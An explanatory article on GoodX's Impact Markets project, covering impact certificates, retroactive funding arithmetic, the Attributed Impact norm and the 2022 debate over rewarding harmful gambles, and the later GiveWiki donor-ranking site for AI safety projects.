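# Impact Markets (GoodX): impact certificates and retroactive funding for AI safety

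## The idea of paying for good work afterwards, and the market GoodX designed (to spring 2022)

Impact Markets was a project of GoodX, a small company that Dawn Drescher ran with Dony Christie, Matt Brooks and a few others. It aimed to let donors and foundations pay for charitable work after it had succeeded, instead of before it started. The team belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and time to do the most good. The project came to focus on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. From 2021 the team designed a market in tradable certificates. In early 2023 it dropped the certificates and turned to a website that ranked AI safety donors by their record.

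Charities normally raise money based on a plan. If a group needs $20,000 to hold a conference, it applies to a foundation, which has to guess whether the conference will go well. Retroactive funding means paying for charitable work once its results are visible. The foundation announces that it will pay for good conferences that have already taken place. The organisers still need the $20,000 beforehand, so they get it from a seed investor in return for a share of any later payment. If the conference goes well, the foundation (in this role a retro funder) buys the credit for it, and the organisers and the investor divide the money. If it goes badly, the foundation pays nothing and the investor loses the $20,000. An impact market is a system in which projects, seed investors and retro funders trade shares in the credit for charitable work.

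### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea of a tradable certificate comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Certificates of impact*, Christiano (2014) suggested that anyone who does something good could declare a certificate for it and sell all or part of it. An altruist who uses the system treats owning a deed's certificate as equivalent to having done the deed, and so should pay as much for the certificate as for making the deed happen. Buyers should accept a certificate only if it comes from the people who did the work and no other certificate exists for the same work. Investors could then finance a malaria vaccine and, if it worked, sell their certificates to a philanthropist who cares about malaria but could never have judged whether the laboratory would succeed.

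Christiano wanted this for several reasons. Predicting which new kinds of charitable work will succeed is expensive and inaccurate, and the person who can do a project is often neither the one who wants to pay for it nor the one who can judge it. A price lets them cooperate. Teams and donors would also have to settle openly who was responsible for what. Christiano saw a drawback too. Suppose certificates for cosmology research trade at the price of the most expensive piece of research anyone still buys. Physicists who produce some cosmology as a by-product of other work then collect that price as well, and the funders have paid for something that would have happened anyway. This would hurt the first funders to adopt the system most. Christiano guessed that so many cheap opportunities go unused that taking them mattered more.

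Christiano then set up The Impact Purchase with the researcher Katja Grace, which offered money for certificates. In *Why certificates*, Christiano and Grace (2015) compared buying a certificate to buying a car rather than a share in the carmaker, because the buyer gets a result but no stake in an organisation.

Governments used social impact bonds to pay for results. Investors finance a social programme, and a government or foundation repays them with a premium if the programme meets targets that the contract set in advance. Drescher (2023), in *The Retroactive Funding Landscape*, says the bonds appeal to payers who want little variation in what their money achieves and so pay investors to carry the risk. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, applied retroactive payment to public goods such as open-source software, which attract few ordinary investors because everyone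 can use them for free. Optimism, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, adopted the method. *What happened to impact markets*, a later account from the funding platform Manifund, traces the idea to Christiano and Buterin.

### The team and its design

Drescher came to the project after running a charity and closing it because he had concluded that it was not the best use of resources. Christie was a cofounder, Brooks worked part time alongside another startup, and Kenny Bambridge was also on the early team. By its own account, the team spent June 2021 to March 2022 mostly on risks, above all the problem that investors can lose only the money they put in, while the harm a project can do has no such limit. Drescher and Brooks later summed up the aim as "Pay for outcomes, not for promises". They also reported an investment through the regranting programme of the Future Fund, a foundation with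 money from the crypto exchange FTX.

Drescher published the design in spring 2022 as *Toward Impact Markets*. It has four parts, which the team wanted to add to existing financial markets one after another.

The market depends on retro funders, who announce what kind of work they value and buy it when they see it. Social impact bonds fix their metrics in advance, but Drescher thought this mostly impossible for the work in question, and wanted founders and investors to learn the funders' values by reading what they publish and talking to them. Investors would be betting on money that might arrive years later, so the design includes asking retro funders to commit firmly to a budget, if they can, and to give a few years' notice if they ever withdraw.

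Impact certificates come next. These are contracts that describe one piece of charitable work and record who owns which share of the credit for it. Christiano had treated a certificate as a moral stand-in for the deed, but the GoodX team wanted it to mean no more than any other contract. An auction platform would then bring buyers and sellers together, because investors hesitate to buy certificates they may not be able to resell. Much later, charities might issue stock, or third parties might create derivatives that track the combined price of all of one charity's certificates, because most investors would know and trust a particular charity without having a view on which of its projects was the better buy.

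Drescher and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in effective altruism, worked out four rules for certificates:

- A certificate should be as clear and concrete as possible.
- Everyone who holds legal rights in the work, and nobody else, should issue it together.
- It should be consumable, meaning that an owner can retire it for good so that nobody can sell it again.
- It should be incremental, meaning that it requires no change to existing financial markets.

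The team thought clarity and joint issue were crucial but was unsure whether the market needed the other two. In the design's good example, an author promises to publish, within a stated year, a paper proving a stated result. The author names the coauthor and offers half of the credit for sale, while the coauthor keeps the rest. The paper has obvious owners, and anyone can check whether it exists. The bad example reads: "I, Hancock, will use my superpowers to do something for animal rights." A buyer cannot tell whether this means campaigning against a corporation or handing out leaflets, and the wording would also cover harmful acts. Concreteness alone is not enough. If someone sells a certificate for handing out 1,000 vegan leaflets at a London station, a reader who turns vegan and starts leafleting may want to sell the credit for that, and it is unclear how much of it the first leafleter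 has already sold.

The team's first prototype, a program on an Ethereum test network, ran an auction in which prices could only rise. The highest bidder owned the certificate, had to sell it to anyone who bid a set percentage more, and passed part of the profit to the issuer. In case too few good retro funders came, Drescher added a "pot of money". Certificate holders would pay into the pot as a bet on their certificate, a jury of experts would later decide which projects had succeeded, and the pot would be used to buy shares in those projects from the people who had bet on them. Unless donors add money, the pot can pay the winners only with what the losers put in. In a worked example with a $1 million distribution of bed nets, the pot spent about $1.86 million and every party gained, but Drescher conceded that the team had needed a while to find numbers at which the investors made a profit.

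### The arithmetic

The economic case for paying afterwards depends on how likely the funder and the investor each think a project is to succeed. If a project costs C and the funder gives it a probability p of success, a funder who pays in advance has to finance 1/p such projects on average to get one success, at a total cost of C/p. A funder who cares only about average results can therefore pay up to C/p for a finished success and be no worse off. A seed investor who knows the project better and gives it a probability q breaks even at a price of C/q. If q is higher than p, any price between C/q and C/p leaves both sides better off. If the two estimates are equal, the trade creates no gain for them to share.

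Investors also want a return, and the two sides may face different costs. In the follow-up article *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, Drescher writes B for the growth an investor could get elsewhere (1.3 for a riskless 30%). If the project costs the funder c_f, counting the time spent on vetting, and the investor c_i, the investor can expect to receive up to q × c_f/p on an outlay of c_i. The deal is worth making when

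(c_f / c_i) × (q / p) > B.

A new team might have a project that costs $1 million, whether the funder or the investor finances it. The funder gives it a 10% chance of success, so it will pay up to $10 million if the project succeeds. The investor gives it a 20% chance and, even with a 30% benchmark return, will accept anything above $6.5 million. That leaves $3.5 million to bargain over. Another $1 million project might come from a charity that has done the same thing ten times without failing. The funder puts its chance of success at 99% and the investor at 99.5%. The funder will pay only about $10,000 on top of the $1 million to avoid the risk, but an investor who can earn 10% elsewhere wants at least $100,000, so they make no deal.

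*Toward Impact Markets* has a looser version of the argument, in which a funder spends a day vetting each proposed conference and picks a success one time in five. Drescher writes that this funder could buy successful conferences at five times the price and still gain. At $20,000 a conference, five grants cost $100,000 and yield one success, and buying one success at five times the price also costs $100,000. The funder's gain is therefore five days of vetting saved and some interest earned by paying later. An investor who picks no better than the funder spends $100,000 on five conferences, collects $100,000 for the one success, and earns nothing for the vetting. The gain has to come from an investor who needs less time to vet, perhaps because the organisers are friends, or who chooses better. An investor who picks two successes in five spends $50,000 per success, which leaves $50,000 per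 success for the two sides to divide.

Drescher then doubles the multiple to ten, arguing that a funder who already trusts this type of conference saves half of its evaluation time. The doubling works only if evaluating a project costs as much as funding it, which *Chaining Retroactive Funders* explicitly assumes. If a day of a grantmaker's time costs $1,000, saving five days adds $5,000 to what the funder can pay for a $20,000 conference, far less than the extra $100,000 that doubling the multiple implies. The assumption is about right for a $1,000 grant to a lone researcher. This is why Drescher later stressed the "long tail" of small projects and independent researchers, which large foundations ignore because reviewing them costs too much relative to the grant.

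Waiting also reduces the gain. Drescher calculates that an investor with twice the funder's hit rate, who could earn 30% a year elsewhere, could wait eight to nine years for payment. That figure looks far too high. It compares the investor's profit on one success, which is ten times an average seed investment, with the growth of a single seed investment. But the investor has to put in ten units to earn that profit (five projects, each taking one unit of money and one of time) and gets twenty back. Money growing at 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years, so if payment took longer than that, the investor would have done better elsewhere. Drescher expects it to take one to three years to learn whether a scientific paper has been written, published and read, and ten years for most of its value to become clear. Retro funders who want profit-seeking investors would therefore have to pay based on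 early signs of a project's value.

Safe projects leave investors little room to profit. At p = 0.9, the funder will pay at most 1.11 times the cost, so even an investor who is certain of success earns 11% at best, before fees and however long the project takes. Drescher (2023), in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*, therefore recommended impact markets for small, young, speculative projects and not for charities with strong records. Funders who dread failure, or whose by-laws forbid risky grants, might still pay a disproportionate fee to remove the last 10% of risk. Drescher acknowledged in a later edition that the bed nets in the design's worked example were probably too safe.

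The team also estimated the benefit of the whole system by multiplying six ranges. These included 1 to 20 times as much seed funding and 1 to 10 times better allocation because investors move in different social circles. The result was an improvement of 60 to 11,000 times over existing funding. Drescher did not trust this estimate much. Multiplying many guesses can easily produce large numbers, any of the factors could turn out to be below one, and the model leaves out rare disasters. The range for seed funding draws on evidence that prize contests attract investments of up to fifty times the prize money. Investors in such contests lose heavily as a group, so this part of the benefit depends on new, optimistic investors continuing to join.

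### The Retrofunder's Dilemma

None of this works unless someone pays at the end. *Chaining Retroactive Funders* proposes finding those buyers in the future. For example, a cultured-meat startup that cannot afford research now could commit to buying the credit for that research from earlier retro funders if it ever goes public. Drescher suggests that if one in five projects fails between the two purchases, the startup might pay 120% of the earlier price. By the C/p rule it should be 125%, since the earlier funders' four sales have to cover their five purchases.

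Having several retro funders creates a different problem, which Drescher named the Retrofunder's Dilemma. If two foundations value the same work, each does best when the other pays for it. Each may then keep narrowing its rules to reward only work that nobody else would, leaving work that everyone agrees is good unpaid. Charities already see this pattern among ordinary donors, who save their money for niche projects and hope that others will fill a popular charity's budget.

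To stop seed investors from waiting, Drescher favoured auctions that give early buyers a better price. Retro funders are not after profit, so they need a different solution. One candidate is an assurance contract, in which each party promises to pay only if the others promise enough. In *Impact Markets*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the same arrangement for investors. In his example, all the commitments take effect together, as on Kickstarter, once one investor commits to the last $300,000 of a project's shares. A dominant assurance contract also pays a bonus to those who pledged if the total falls short. Drescher's other candidate was the S-Process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to divide money according to participants' estimates of how much good each further dollar would do at each project. Drescher thought many lay donors would have no clear estimates and would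 need a simpler version.

A retro funder could also announce a prize, wait for the work and then keep the money. Drescher replied that a funder could do this only once, and that new funders could earn trust by starting with small prizes or placing the money in escrow. In 2023, Drescher wrote that GoodX was still far from facing the dilemma itself because it had found hardly any retro funders.

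## How to avoid rewarding harmful gambles: Attributed Impact and the dispute of 2022

A certificate is worthless whether its project achieved nothing or did great harm, so investors' losses are limited but the harm a project can do is not. Drescher called this gap "distribution mismatch". In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), Ofer Givoli and Owen Cotton-Barratt credit Ryan Carey as probably the first person to point out the risk.

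In the discussion under their post, a participant imagined a harmful project with a 10% chance of turning out well. If it does, its certificates will sell for $1 million. If it does not, they will be worth nothing, so investors should pay about $100,000 for them today. To see what this price leaves out, assume for illustration that the good outcome is worth $1 million to the world and that the project does $2 million of harm in the other 90% of cases. Its expected value is then

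0.1 × $1 million − 0.9 × $2 million = −$1.7 million.

The certificates would still cost $100,000, and they would cost the same if the harm were $2 billion. If the project needs $50,000 to start, an investor who provides it in return for all the certificates can expect to double the money. Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* gives a similar example, in which a $1 million malaria project would bring $5 million in benefits but has a 25% chance of side effects that cost $100 million. The world loses about $20 million on average, while the investor can expect $3.75 million back.

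Drescher worried most about charities whose best and worst outcomes are both extreme, because investors would be attracted by the upside and bear none of the downside. If the worst outcome is human extinction, investors lose their bet only in a future where they could not have spent the money anyway. Drescher compared the market to a first-aid quiz that awards points for right answers and deducts none for wrong ones. A player can get full marks by ticking every treatment listed for a nosebleed, even though receiving them all would kill most patients.

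### Attributed Impact

Drescher's answer was a rule for what a certificate should be worth, called Attributed Impact and later renamed the Impact Attribution Norm. Retro funders would announce that they follow it, and anyone who hoped to sell to them would have to follow it too. Version 0.3 has five clauses:

- Impact consists of gains from moral trade, meaning compromises that leave people with different values better off by their own standards. Everyone's interests count, including those of animals, future beings and people who take no part in the market. An action has positive value only if it looked robustly good beforehand.
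- The credit belongs to the people who are responsible for the result under widely accepted norms, such as those on ownership and authorship.
- Evaluators compare the result with what would ordinarily have happened, and not with a scenario that the issuer can easily influence or merely asserts.
- Issuers have to make the case for the value of their own work.
- Where evaluators must guess what absent parties would agree to, they assume that those parties favour noncausal decision theories and the Kalai bargaining solution.

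The last clause covers people nobody can negotiate with, such as those not yet born. Under a noncausal decision theory, an agent can have reason to cooperate with someone it will never meet, because agents who reason alike tend to choose alike. The Kalai solution divides the gains from a deal so that no party ends up with less when there is more to share. Drescher thought this property was important for a fast-growing market but was unsure about both the decision theory and the Kalai solution.

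The norm's core rule values a certificate at the lower of the project's ex ante and ex post value. Drescher gives the example of a doctor who treats a mild headache with a drug that is 99% likely to kill the patient. The doctor acted wrongly even if the patient survives and the headache goes away. In the $1 million example, the ex ante value is −$1.7 million, so the certificate is worth −$1.7 million even if the project succeeds and its ex post value is $1 million. A funder who follows the rule pays nothing for it, so an investor who expects to meet only such funders has no reason to buy. The rule also defeats the strategy of running many dangerous projects and issuing certificates only for those that happen to end well.

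Taken literally, though, the rule also penalises harmless long shots. In the comments on the team's first contest, Drescher told entrants that ex ante value caps any later valuation, however well the work turns out. Without the harm, the project in the example has an ex ante value of $100,000. A funder would pay at most $100,000 for a success worth $1 million, so an investor with a 10% chance of receiving that $100,000 can expect only $10,000. Investors who give a project a 10% chance of success must receive ten times its cost if it succeeds to break even, so the rule shuts out every such project whose expected benefits are less than ten times its cost. Many of the speculative projects for which Drescher recommended impact markets could fall into this group. Funders could avoid the problem by using ex ante value only to decide whether to pay at all, and the team's short summaries of the norm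 are closer to this weaker version.

The clause on ordinary comparisons is meant to block extortion. Someone could build a reputation for attacking blockchains, skip a few attacks, and sell the credit for the restraint. Under the norm, evaluators ask what an observer who knows nothing about the seller would have expected, and such an observer would not expect attacks. Drescher had heard, but had not checked, that some companies polluted more, or exaggerated their pollution, before the EU introduced carbon trading, so that later cuts would look larger. Extortion worried Drescher less than the distribution mismatch, because attackers can already threaten funders without a market.

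Counting gains across moral views addresses a different kind of waste. One charity might protect a predator species while another protects its prey by making the predators infertile. Both could sell certificates at a good price even though their work roughly cancels out. Under the norm, progress on one set of values at the expense of another earns nothing. Issuers have to argue that their action is good or neutral on every moral view, or that they offset any harm in a way the affected parties would accept. This test is very demanding, and it fits awkwardly with work that benefits one group and leaves everyone else indifferent, since such work involves no trade. Drescher wanted to value such work positively anyway but had found no elegant way to write that into the definition.

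Drescher conceded that the norm works only if retro funders adopt it and apply it well enough that investors do not expect to fool them. Drescher also conceded that it cannot stop somebody with money from offering $1 million on Twitter for a reckless project, and that funders may overestimate how good a successful project looked at the start. The economist Phil Trammell suggested that issuers register their certificates in advance and open a prediction market on each, so that funders could later see what people had forecast before the work began. Advance registration would also help against fraud, such as someone placing useless machines around the country and, when a hurricane happens to turn away from the coast, claiming that the nearest machine diverted the storm. Negative values remained theoretical because the team had no legal means of making issuers pay for harm.

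### The first marketplace

The team launched its marketplace in May 2022 as an ordinary web app that it ran itself, and tested it with a prize round for posts on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. Drescher and Brooks announced a pool of about $10,000 for posts from May and June, and asked for work that was "morally good, positive-sum, and non-risky". They and Christie would judge the posts in July. The team offered to buy a share of the credit for each chosen post instead of awarding a prize, and authors could decline or ask for more. It left out seed investors for legal reasons.

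In *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest*, Drescher reported 20 valid submissions, from which the team chose nine to reward. Their subjects ranged from training health workers who care for newborns to a shortage of factories for plant-based meat. The judges had planned to use a tool that works out relative values from pairwise comparisons, but Drescher found that it only reproduced numbers already in mind and switched to a spreadsheet. The team then estimated what it would have cost to commission a comparable post and offered to buy 20% of each post at that valuation, since 20% roughly used up the budget. Most authors accepted, and one negotiated a higher price. The team split the shares equally with Austin Chen's prediction-market company, Manifold Markets.

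Only three of the 20 posts (15%) were new, though the team had expected 40%, so most of the entries would have existed without the contest. Drescher concluded that seed investment was crucial, because authors who sell shares cheaply at the start show that they need the money. The judges spent a few extra hours considering the safety of one post and decided that it was probably beneficial. Drescher leaned slightly towards thinking another post was harmful, though not catastrophically so, and the team excluded it. The contest had no investors, so it could not show whether investors would back dangerous projects.

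### The objections of June 2022

Givoli and Cotton-Barratt published their post while the contest was running. They tentatively concluded that launching an impact market at that point would probably do more harm than good. They worried most about AI, biological research and the growth of effective altruism, where a well-meant project can spread dangerous information or speed up a race between AI laboratories. Cotton-Barratt had helped write the rules for certificates, and both thought impact markets could have very high potential if someone found a robust safeguard. They also supported experiments in dividing credit among the contributors to a project.

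Their main objection to Attributed Impact was that the least careful funder sets the price. A certificate is worth as much as the most generous future buyer will pay, even if careful funders refuse to buy it. In the $1 million example, the certificates are still worth $20,000 instead of zero if investors see a 20% chance that a careless funder will buy them after a success. In the discussion, Givoli applied this hypothetically to OpenAI. Even if everyone in effective altruism had thought founding it harmful, certificates for it could have been worth $100 million to investors who saw a 10% chance that someone would later pay $1 billion.

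Drescher, who drafted the team's reply, argued that anyone with money and a Twitter following can already reward whatever they like. The team also doubted that many investors would put serious money into a project that no major retro funder had said it wanted, just in the hope that one would appear later. Drescher compared the site to a bazaar where thieves might sell stolen goods. Once security is strict enough that thieves prefer to sell elsewhere, the bazaar no longer adds to theft. Givoli replied that large-scale retroactive funding did not yet exist for work on catastrophic risks, so these sellers had nowhere else to go. Givoli also argued that the danger would not come from a separate class of criminals, since ordinary investors would face the same incentive. Givoli's argument was stronger. A new market can add risk even if other people can already offer reckless prizes, particularly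 if its success would inspire imitators. The team's point about investors may well have been right for a small market with a few known buyers, but the team wanted the market to grow, and the point gets weaker as it does.

Givoli and Cotton-Barratt also expected simple rules to crowd out careful ones, because "buy what you like" is easier to explain than the five clauses and helps a platform attract users. The team considered the norm a precise version of an idea that most people in effective altruism already find obvious, that an action that was harmful in expectation does not become good through luck. The team's own contest gave the critics some support. Givoli noticed that the announcement urged people to pay for outcomes and mentioned Attributed Impact only under "Other less important details". Drescher explained that hardly anyone read the long explanations and that a chance of winning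 a few hundred dollars did not justify the effort. Drescher then spelled out the ex ante ceiling in the comments and offered to clarify the announcement. Drescher's response was sensible for a small contest, but Givoli feared that the same pressure to simplify would shape later funders' habits.

On hindsight bias, the team pointed to long-running prize contests, whose judges also see the results before deciding and which do not routinely cause disasters. Givoli replied that judges who assess a forum post soon after its publication know little more than its author did. Drescher expected later rounds of an impact market to last a year or two, which gives luck more time to make ex post value differ from ex ante value. A deeper difficulty would remain even without hindsight bias. Givoli thought that most projects with a real chance of preventing a catastrophe also have a real chance of causing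 one, and that usually nobody can reliably say which effect is larger. Christie looked through the contest entries and picked out Alexei Turchin's post on the future of nuclear war as potentially the riskiest, since it might give ideas to bad actors, but added that it could also be the most valuable. The minimum rule cannot be applied to such a case until somebody has estimated the ex ante value, and the team's reply did not explain how funders could do that reliably.

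The last main objection concerned the team itself. People who build a successful impact market might later sell the credit for building it, but they lose little if the market does harm. They would therefore have the same one-sided incentive as any investor when deciding whether to launch, whom to admit and what to delete. Givoli and Cotton-Barratt wanted donors to fund this work only in advance, and retro funders to promise never to buy credit for it. Drescher replied that the team wanted financial security, not wealth, that it would never enter its own work in a contest it was judging, and that it was open to staying out of other contests. But the team had already accepted entries about impact markets, and it wanted to keep rewarding people who found flaws in them. Christie went further and favoured not selling credit for work on impact markets for years or decades, perhaps forever. The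 team accepted much of the objection but did not adopt the ban. Drescher also resisted a promise never to resell certificates the team had bought, arguing that using its own system would help it find faults.

The team's best answers concerned the site as it then existed. It ran on one server with one database, so the team could hide or delete any certificate or shut the whole thing down. Drescher promised to "curate the marketplace with an iron fist" if risks appeared, and offered Givoli and Cotton-Barratt seats on a curation committee. The team would finish the current contest, hold none in July, set up a regular working group on risks and seek advice from people including Christiano, Buterin and the economist Robin Hanson. These measures dealt with the immediate danger. Givoli asked whether central control was only a phase, since the spring design had described a blockchain version, which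 nobody could close, as the likely end point. Drescher said the team had moved away from that plan, partly for safety. Givoli also noted that even a central site becomes harder to close once people have money in it, because closing it wipes out their investments.

Givoli and Cotton-Barratt had asked for at least a weak consensus in effective altruism before anyone launched a market, so that the most optimistic team would not decide for everyone. The Impact Markets team answered that it had launched before it heard of this condition, that it did not know how to measure such a consensus, and that it would welcome a way to obtain one before the next round.

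Several commenters thought the critics were too strict. One pointed out that ordinary startups have the same incentive, since their investors cannot lose more than they put in. Another participant answered that a startup usually grows if its work is good and stops if it is bad, and that people can sue it, whereas the charitable projects that worried the critics have lasting effects even if nobody continues them. Givoli asked what would happen if donors set aside $10 million to buy certificates in five years. The money would go to projects with a chance of looking good afterwards instead of projects that a funder had judged good in advance. Givoli tentatively expected this to be a worse use of the money. The team expected it to be a better one, because investors would find good projects that funders never see. Neither side had data, and the answer depends on how many unfunded projects are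 good ones that funders overlooked and how many they were right to avoid.

### Collateral, insurance and short selling

A commenter called Harsimony proposed making investors pay for harm by requiring everyone who takes part in a project to deposit collateral, which a retro funder can destroy if the project proves harmful. In the example, the investor spends $50,000 and expects a profit of $50,000. If the investor has a 90% chance of losing the deposit, a deposit of about $56,000 is enough to make the investment unattractive, provided that funders recognise the harm and act on it. The deposit would have to be $2 million to make the investor bear all of the harm. Somebody therefore has to estimate the possible harms of every project in advance, and a deposit that is too high will deter good but risky work. The proposal is also hard to apply when nobody knows who the future funders will be.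 Drescher had already accepted that no deposit would be large enough for disasters that could end civilisation.

Insurance would shift the estimate to an insurer, who has a reason to get it right. An issuer would have to buy a policy that covers the full harm, which a trusted board would assess afterwards. In the example, a fair premium is 90% of $2 million, or $1.8 million. The certificates could never earn that much, so the project would not go ahead. Drescher liked this idea best, partly because it would also give auditors of certificates a reason to be careful. But issuers would have to buy the policy before they start, when few of them expect to sell any certificates, and insurers would have to trust the board. Insurers also cannot pay for a global catastrophe, so the proposal suits harms that are large but small enough for a company to cover.

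Drescher's design had included short selling. A short seller borrows certificates, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. At a price of $100,000, the short seller in the example gains $100,000 in 90% of cases and loses $900,000 in the other 10%. On average they break even, and at any lower price they would lose money. Nobody can expect to profit by pushing the price down, because $100,000 is a correct forecast of the certificates' average payout, which does not account for the harm. Short selling can help where investors have overestimated what funders will pay, for example because they missed evidence that a careful funder would reject the project. Short selling therefore depends on the norm and cannot replace it. Drescher's design also let people who expose a harmful project sell certificates for having done so, which is a simpler way to get such evidence.

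The 2022 contest invited such exposés, but it had no collateral, insurance or short selling and relied mainly on the team's own judgement. In *Impact Markets*, Alexander discussed two similar checks and saw drawbacks in both. Funders could consider a project's original risks, which Alexander took to be Givoli and Cotton-Barratt's conclusion, or the marketplace could refuse to list dangerous projects. Under the rules of a later grants round, quoted in the *impact market* entry of a wiki about Alexander's blog, the organisers would screen projects before listing them, remove those that risked severe harm and encourage funders not to reward work that could have caused harm. All this requires people to assess projects in advance, work that retroactive funding was supposed to save. Alexander acknowledged this drawback but thought it somewhat easier to spot possible bad effects than to predict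 whether a project will succeed.

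## From certificates to donor scores: AI Safety Impact Markets and GiveWiki (late 2022 to 2023)

By April 2023 GoodX had stopped issuing certificates and kept the existing ones on its website only as an archive. In a FAQ from that month, Drescher explained that certificates took too much work to issue. Founders had to spell out their plans, name their contributors and promise never to issue an overlapping certificate. Few would do that without a fairly firm promise of funding, which GoodX could not give.

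The law was another obstacle. In the US, only accredited investors, who must meet an income or wealth threshold, could legally trade certificates. If GoodX helped even these investors find one another, it would come under the rules for broker-dealers, the firms that arrange securities trades. Drescher thought that solving this for the US alone could easily cost more than $100,000 in legal fees and might still fail. The team found no expert on trades between accredited investors in different countries.

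Retro funders were also very hard to find. The team spent several months looking for them and gave talks at effective altruism conferences, but only two showed interest. One was Scott Alexander, who had written in *Impact Markets* about running ACX Grants, his blog's grants programme, through such a market. Both funders depended on money from the Future Fund and lost most of it when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Charitable funding in general became scarcer, and Drescher stopped expecting the search to get easier. Alexander later tried certificates with Manifund, which turned to regranting in mid-2023, according to *What happened to impact markets*.

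The shortage of funders probably mattered most. If a foundation had committed $1 million to buying certificates, founders would have had a reason to do the paperwork, and $100,000 in legal fees might have been worth paying. The legal problem was still serious, because it had already kept seed investors out of the 2022 contest. Even if the market grew, Drescher expected individual projects to be too small for the continuous trading, indices and futures that the team had once planned. Most projects needed only $10,000 to $100,000 to start, and all the certificates of even a very successful one would rarely be worth more than $1 million to $10 million.

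### How GoodX was financed

In spring 2022 the team asked for $100,000 so that its members could spend more time on the project, and for between $10,000 and $1 million for trial purchases. The one outside investment it reported came through the Future Fund's regranting programme, which gave independent part-time grantmakers budgets, typically $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend as they saw fit. The size of the investment, the name of the grantmaker who recommended it, and whether all the money arrived before the fund closed are not public. GoodX's accounts and any later investors are not public either.

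GoodX was a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. It could sell shares, so Drescher asked in an EA Forum profile for funding, preferably as SAFE investments rather than donations. A SAFE investor pays now and receives shares when the company next raises money. GoodX hoped to earn fees later by verifying charitable impact and setting standards for it.

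### A ranking in place of a market

The new website was called AI Safety Impact Markets, and the team renamed it GiveWiki later in 2023. Founders could post a project in about five minutes by pasting in an old grant application and adding a link to a payment page. Donors paid the project directly and registered the gift on the site, and the project confirmed it. Once the project finished, evaluators judged the results, and donors who had supported good projects early rose in a public ranking. Other donors could see what the top-ranked donors were currently supporting. Nobody traded anything that could be turned into dollars, so people in any country could take part without being accredited investors.

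Early supporters thus earned influence over other people's donations instead of a share of a later payment. A large funder could still add a prize, in cash or as a budget for top donors to give away. In an edited talk on the team's Impact Markets blog, Drescher said the ranking was meant to connect two groups. Some people work full time to earn money for charity and have only a few hours a year to decide where to give it. Others work in AI safety, or share a flat with someone who does, and learn which projects are promising without trying. Drescher compared the second group to business angels, who fund startups too small for venture capital firms. He limited the site to AI safety to keep the audience small and because the team could recruit evaluators from its own networks.

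GoodX saw the ranking as the first of three phases. Once the site had about 100 monthly active users, the team wanted to introduce a play currency, impact credits or impact marks. Top donors would receive it and gradually take over most of the evaluating, while GoodX's own evaluators stayed on in case donors with bad values rose to the top. In the last phase, which Drescher placed in the distant future, people would buy and sell impact credits for dollars, as companies do with carbon credits. For-profit investors would fund projects to earn credits, and governments could place standing orders to buy them. Because all credits would be interchangeable, they would not be split into small, separate markets as certificates were.

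In May 2023 Linda Linsefors, who later became one of the site's evaluators, asked whether the site was still an impact market, since it looked to her like a fundraising platform. Drescher suggested that "impact aggregator" might be the better term for now. The team had kept the word "market" because it did not want to drop the name and then bring it back a year later.

### How the scores worked

The algorithm first gave each donor a share of each project they had supported. The share was larger if the donor gave more or gave earlier. Only the order of donations counted, so it made no difference whether the second donor followed a day or a year after the first. The algorithm then multiplied each share by the evaluators' score for the project and added up the results:

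donor score = sum over all projects of (donor's share × project's evaluation).

The talk illustrates this with two invented projects, Antiviral Algae and Rainwater Refinement, which evaluators scored at 200 and 100. Each had three donors, one of whom gave first and another the most. The shares below are assumptions for illustration, since they are not given in the talk.

| Donor | Project | Donation | Assumed share | Donor score |
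|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Antiviral Algae | third, largest | 45% | 90 |
| Alex | Antiviral Algae | first | 35% | 70 |
| River | Rainwater Refinement | third, largest | 45% | 45 |
| Avery | Antiviral Algae | second | 20% | 40 |
| Ryan | Rainwater Refinement | first | 35% | 35 |
| Rowan | Rainwater Refinement | second | 20% | 20 |

Ash and Alex come first and second, as they do in the talk. With these shares, Avery also finishes ahead of Ryan, the first to back the other project, because evaluators liked Antiviral Algae twice as much.

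The score is a sum, not an average, so it rewards donors for the amount of success they have funded rather than how often they were right. A foundation that funds 100 projects of which ten succeed can easily outscore a careful donor who made only three gifts, all to successful projects. Drescher also saw a risk that one large early gift to an outstanding project could keep a donor at the top for years. The team therefore tried one version of the score that ignored the size of donations and another that counted only the past year. Ignoring size, however, would have let donors collect points cheaply by making a token first gift to every new project.

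Projects had a separate support score, which determined their place in the recommendations. It depended on the size and order of a project's donations and on the rank of the donors. In comments on the website LessWrong, Drescher explained that the algorithm used a donor's rank rather than the donor score because wealth is probably distributed much more unequally than expertise. With 92 donors in the ranking, the first would have 92 points of influence and the second 91, even if the first had ten times the donor score.

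The algorithm also excluded any donor who had more than 90% of the influence on a project's score. If a top donor accounted for 95% of a project's support, only the smaller donors' 5% counted. If more small donors then registered gifts and the top donor's share fell to 89%, the top donor counted in full and the project's score jumped. Drescher blamed this rule for a sharp drop in scores in the December 2023 ranking, where the first 22 projects scored between 186 and 213 and the 23rd scored far lower.

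The rule had a sensible purpose, since one donor's opinion is weak evidence and Drescher did not want anyone to have that much power. But it worked against the site's main aim of finding good projects that few people knew about. In the April FAQ, Drescher had told founders that a donation from a top donor would move their project far up the list. Under the 90% rule, that donation would have no effect if the project had no other registered support.

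### The evaluation round of November 2023

Two evaluation rounds small enough for three people to coordinate in a call preceded the first larger one. *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* (Drescher, 2023) named ten evaluators the team had recruited, among them Linsefors, Charbel-Raphael Segerie and Dima Krasheninnikov. Some turned out to have no time. The team chose projects that were seeking donations and had annual budgets of at most a few hundred thousand dollars, and mostly considered work from 2023.

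The evaluators were supposed to score each project's individual outputs, such as papers, videos and events, for quality and impact, and also rate the project as a whole. But after about eight weeks, only ten outputs had more than one evaluation, and only two had more than two. AI Safety Support and AI Safety Events were far ahead, but their leads were based on scores from only one or two people. Drescher suspected the optimizer's curse, in which the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. The team discarded the output scores and decided to use only whole-project ratings in future.

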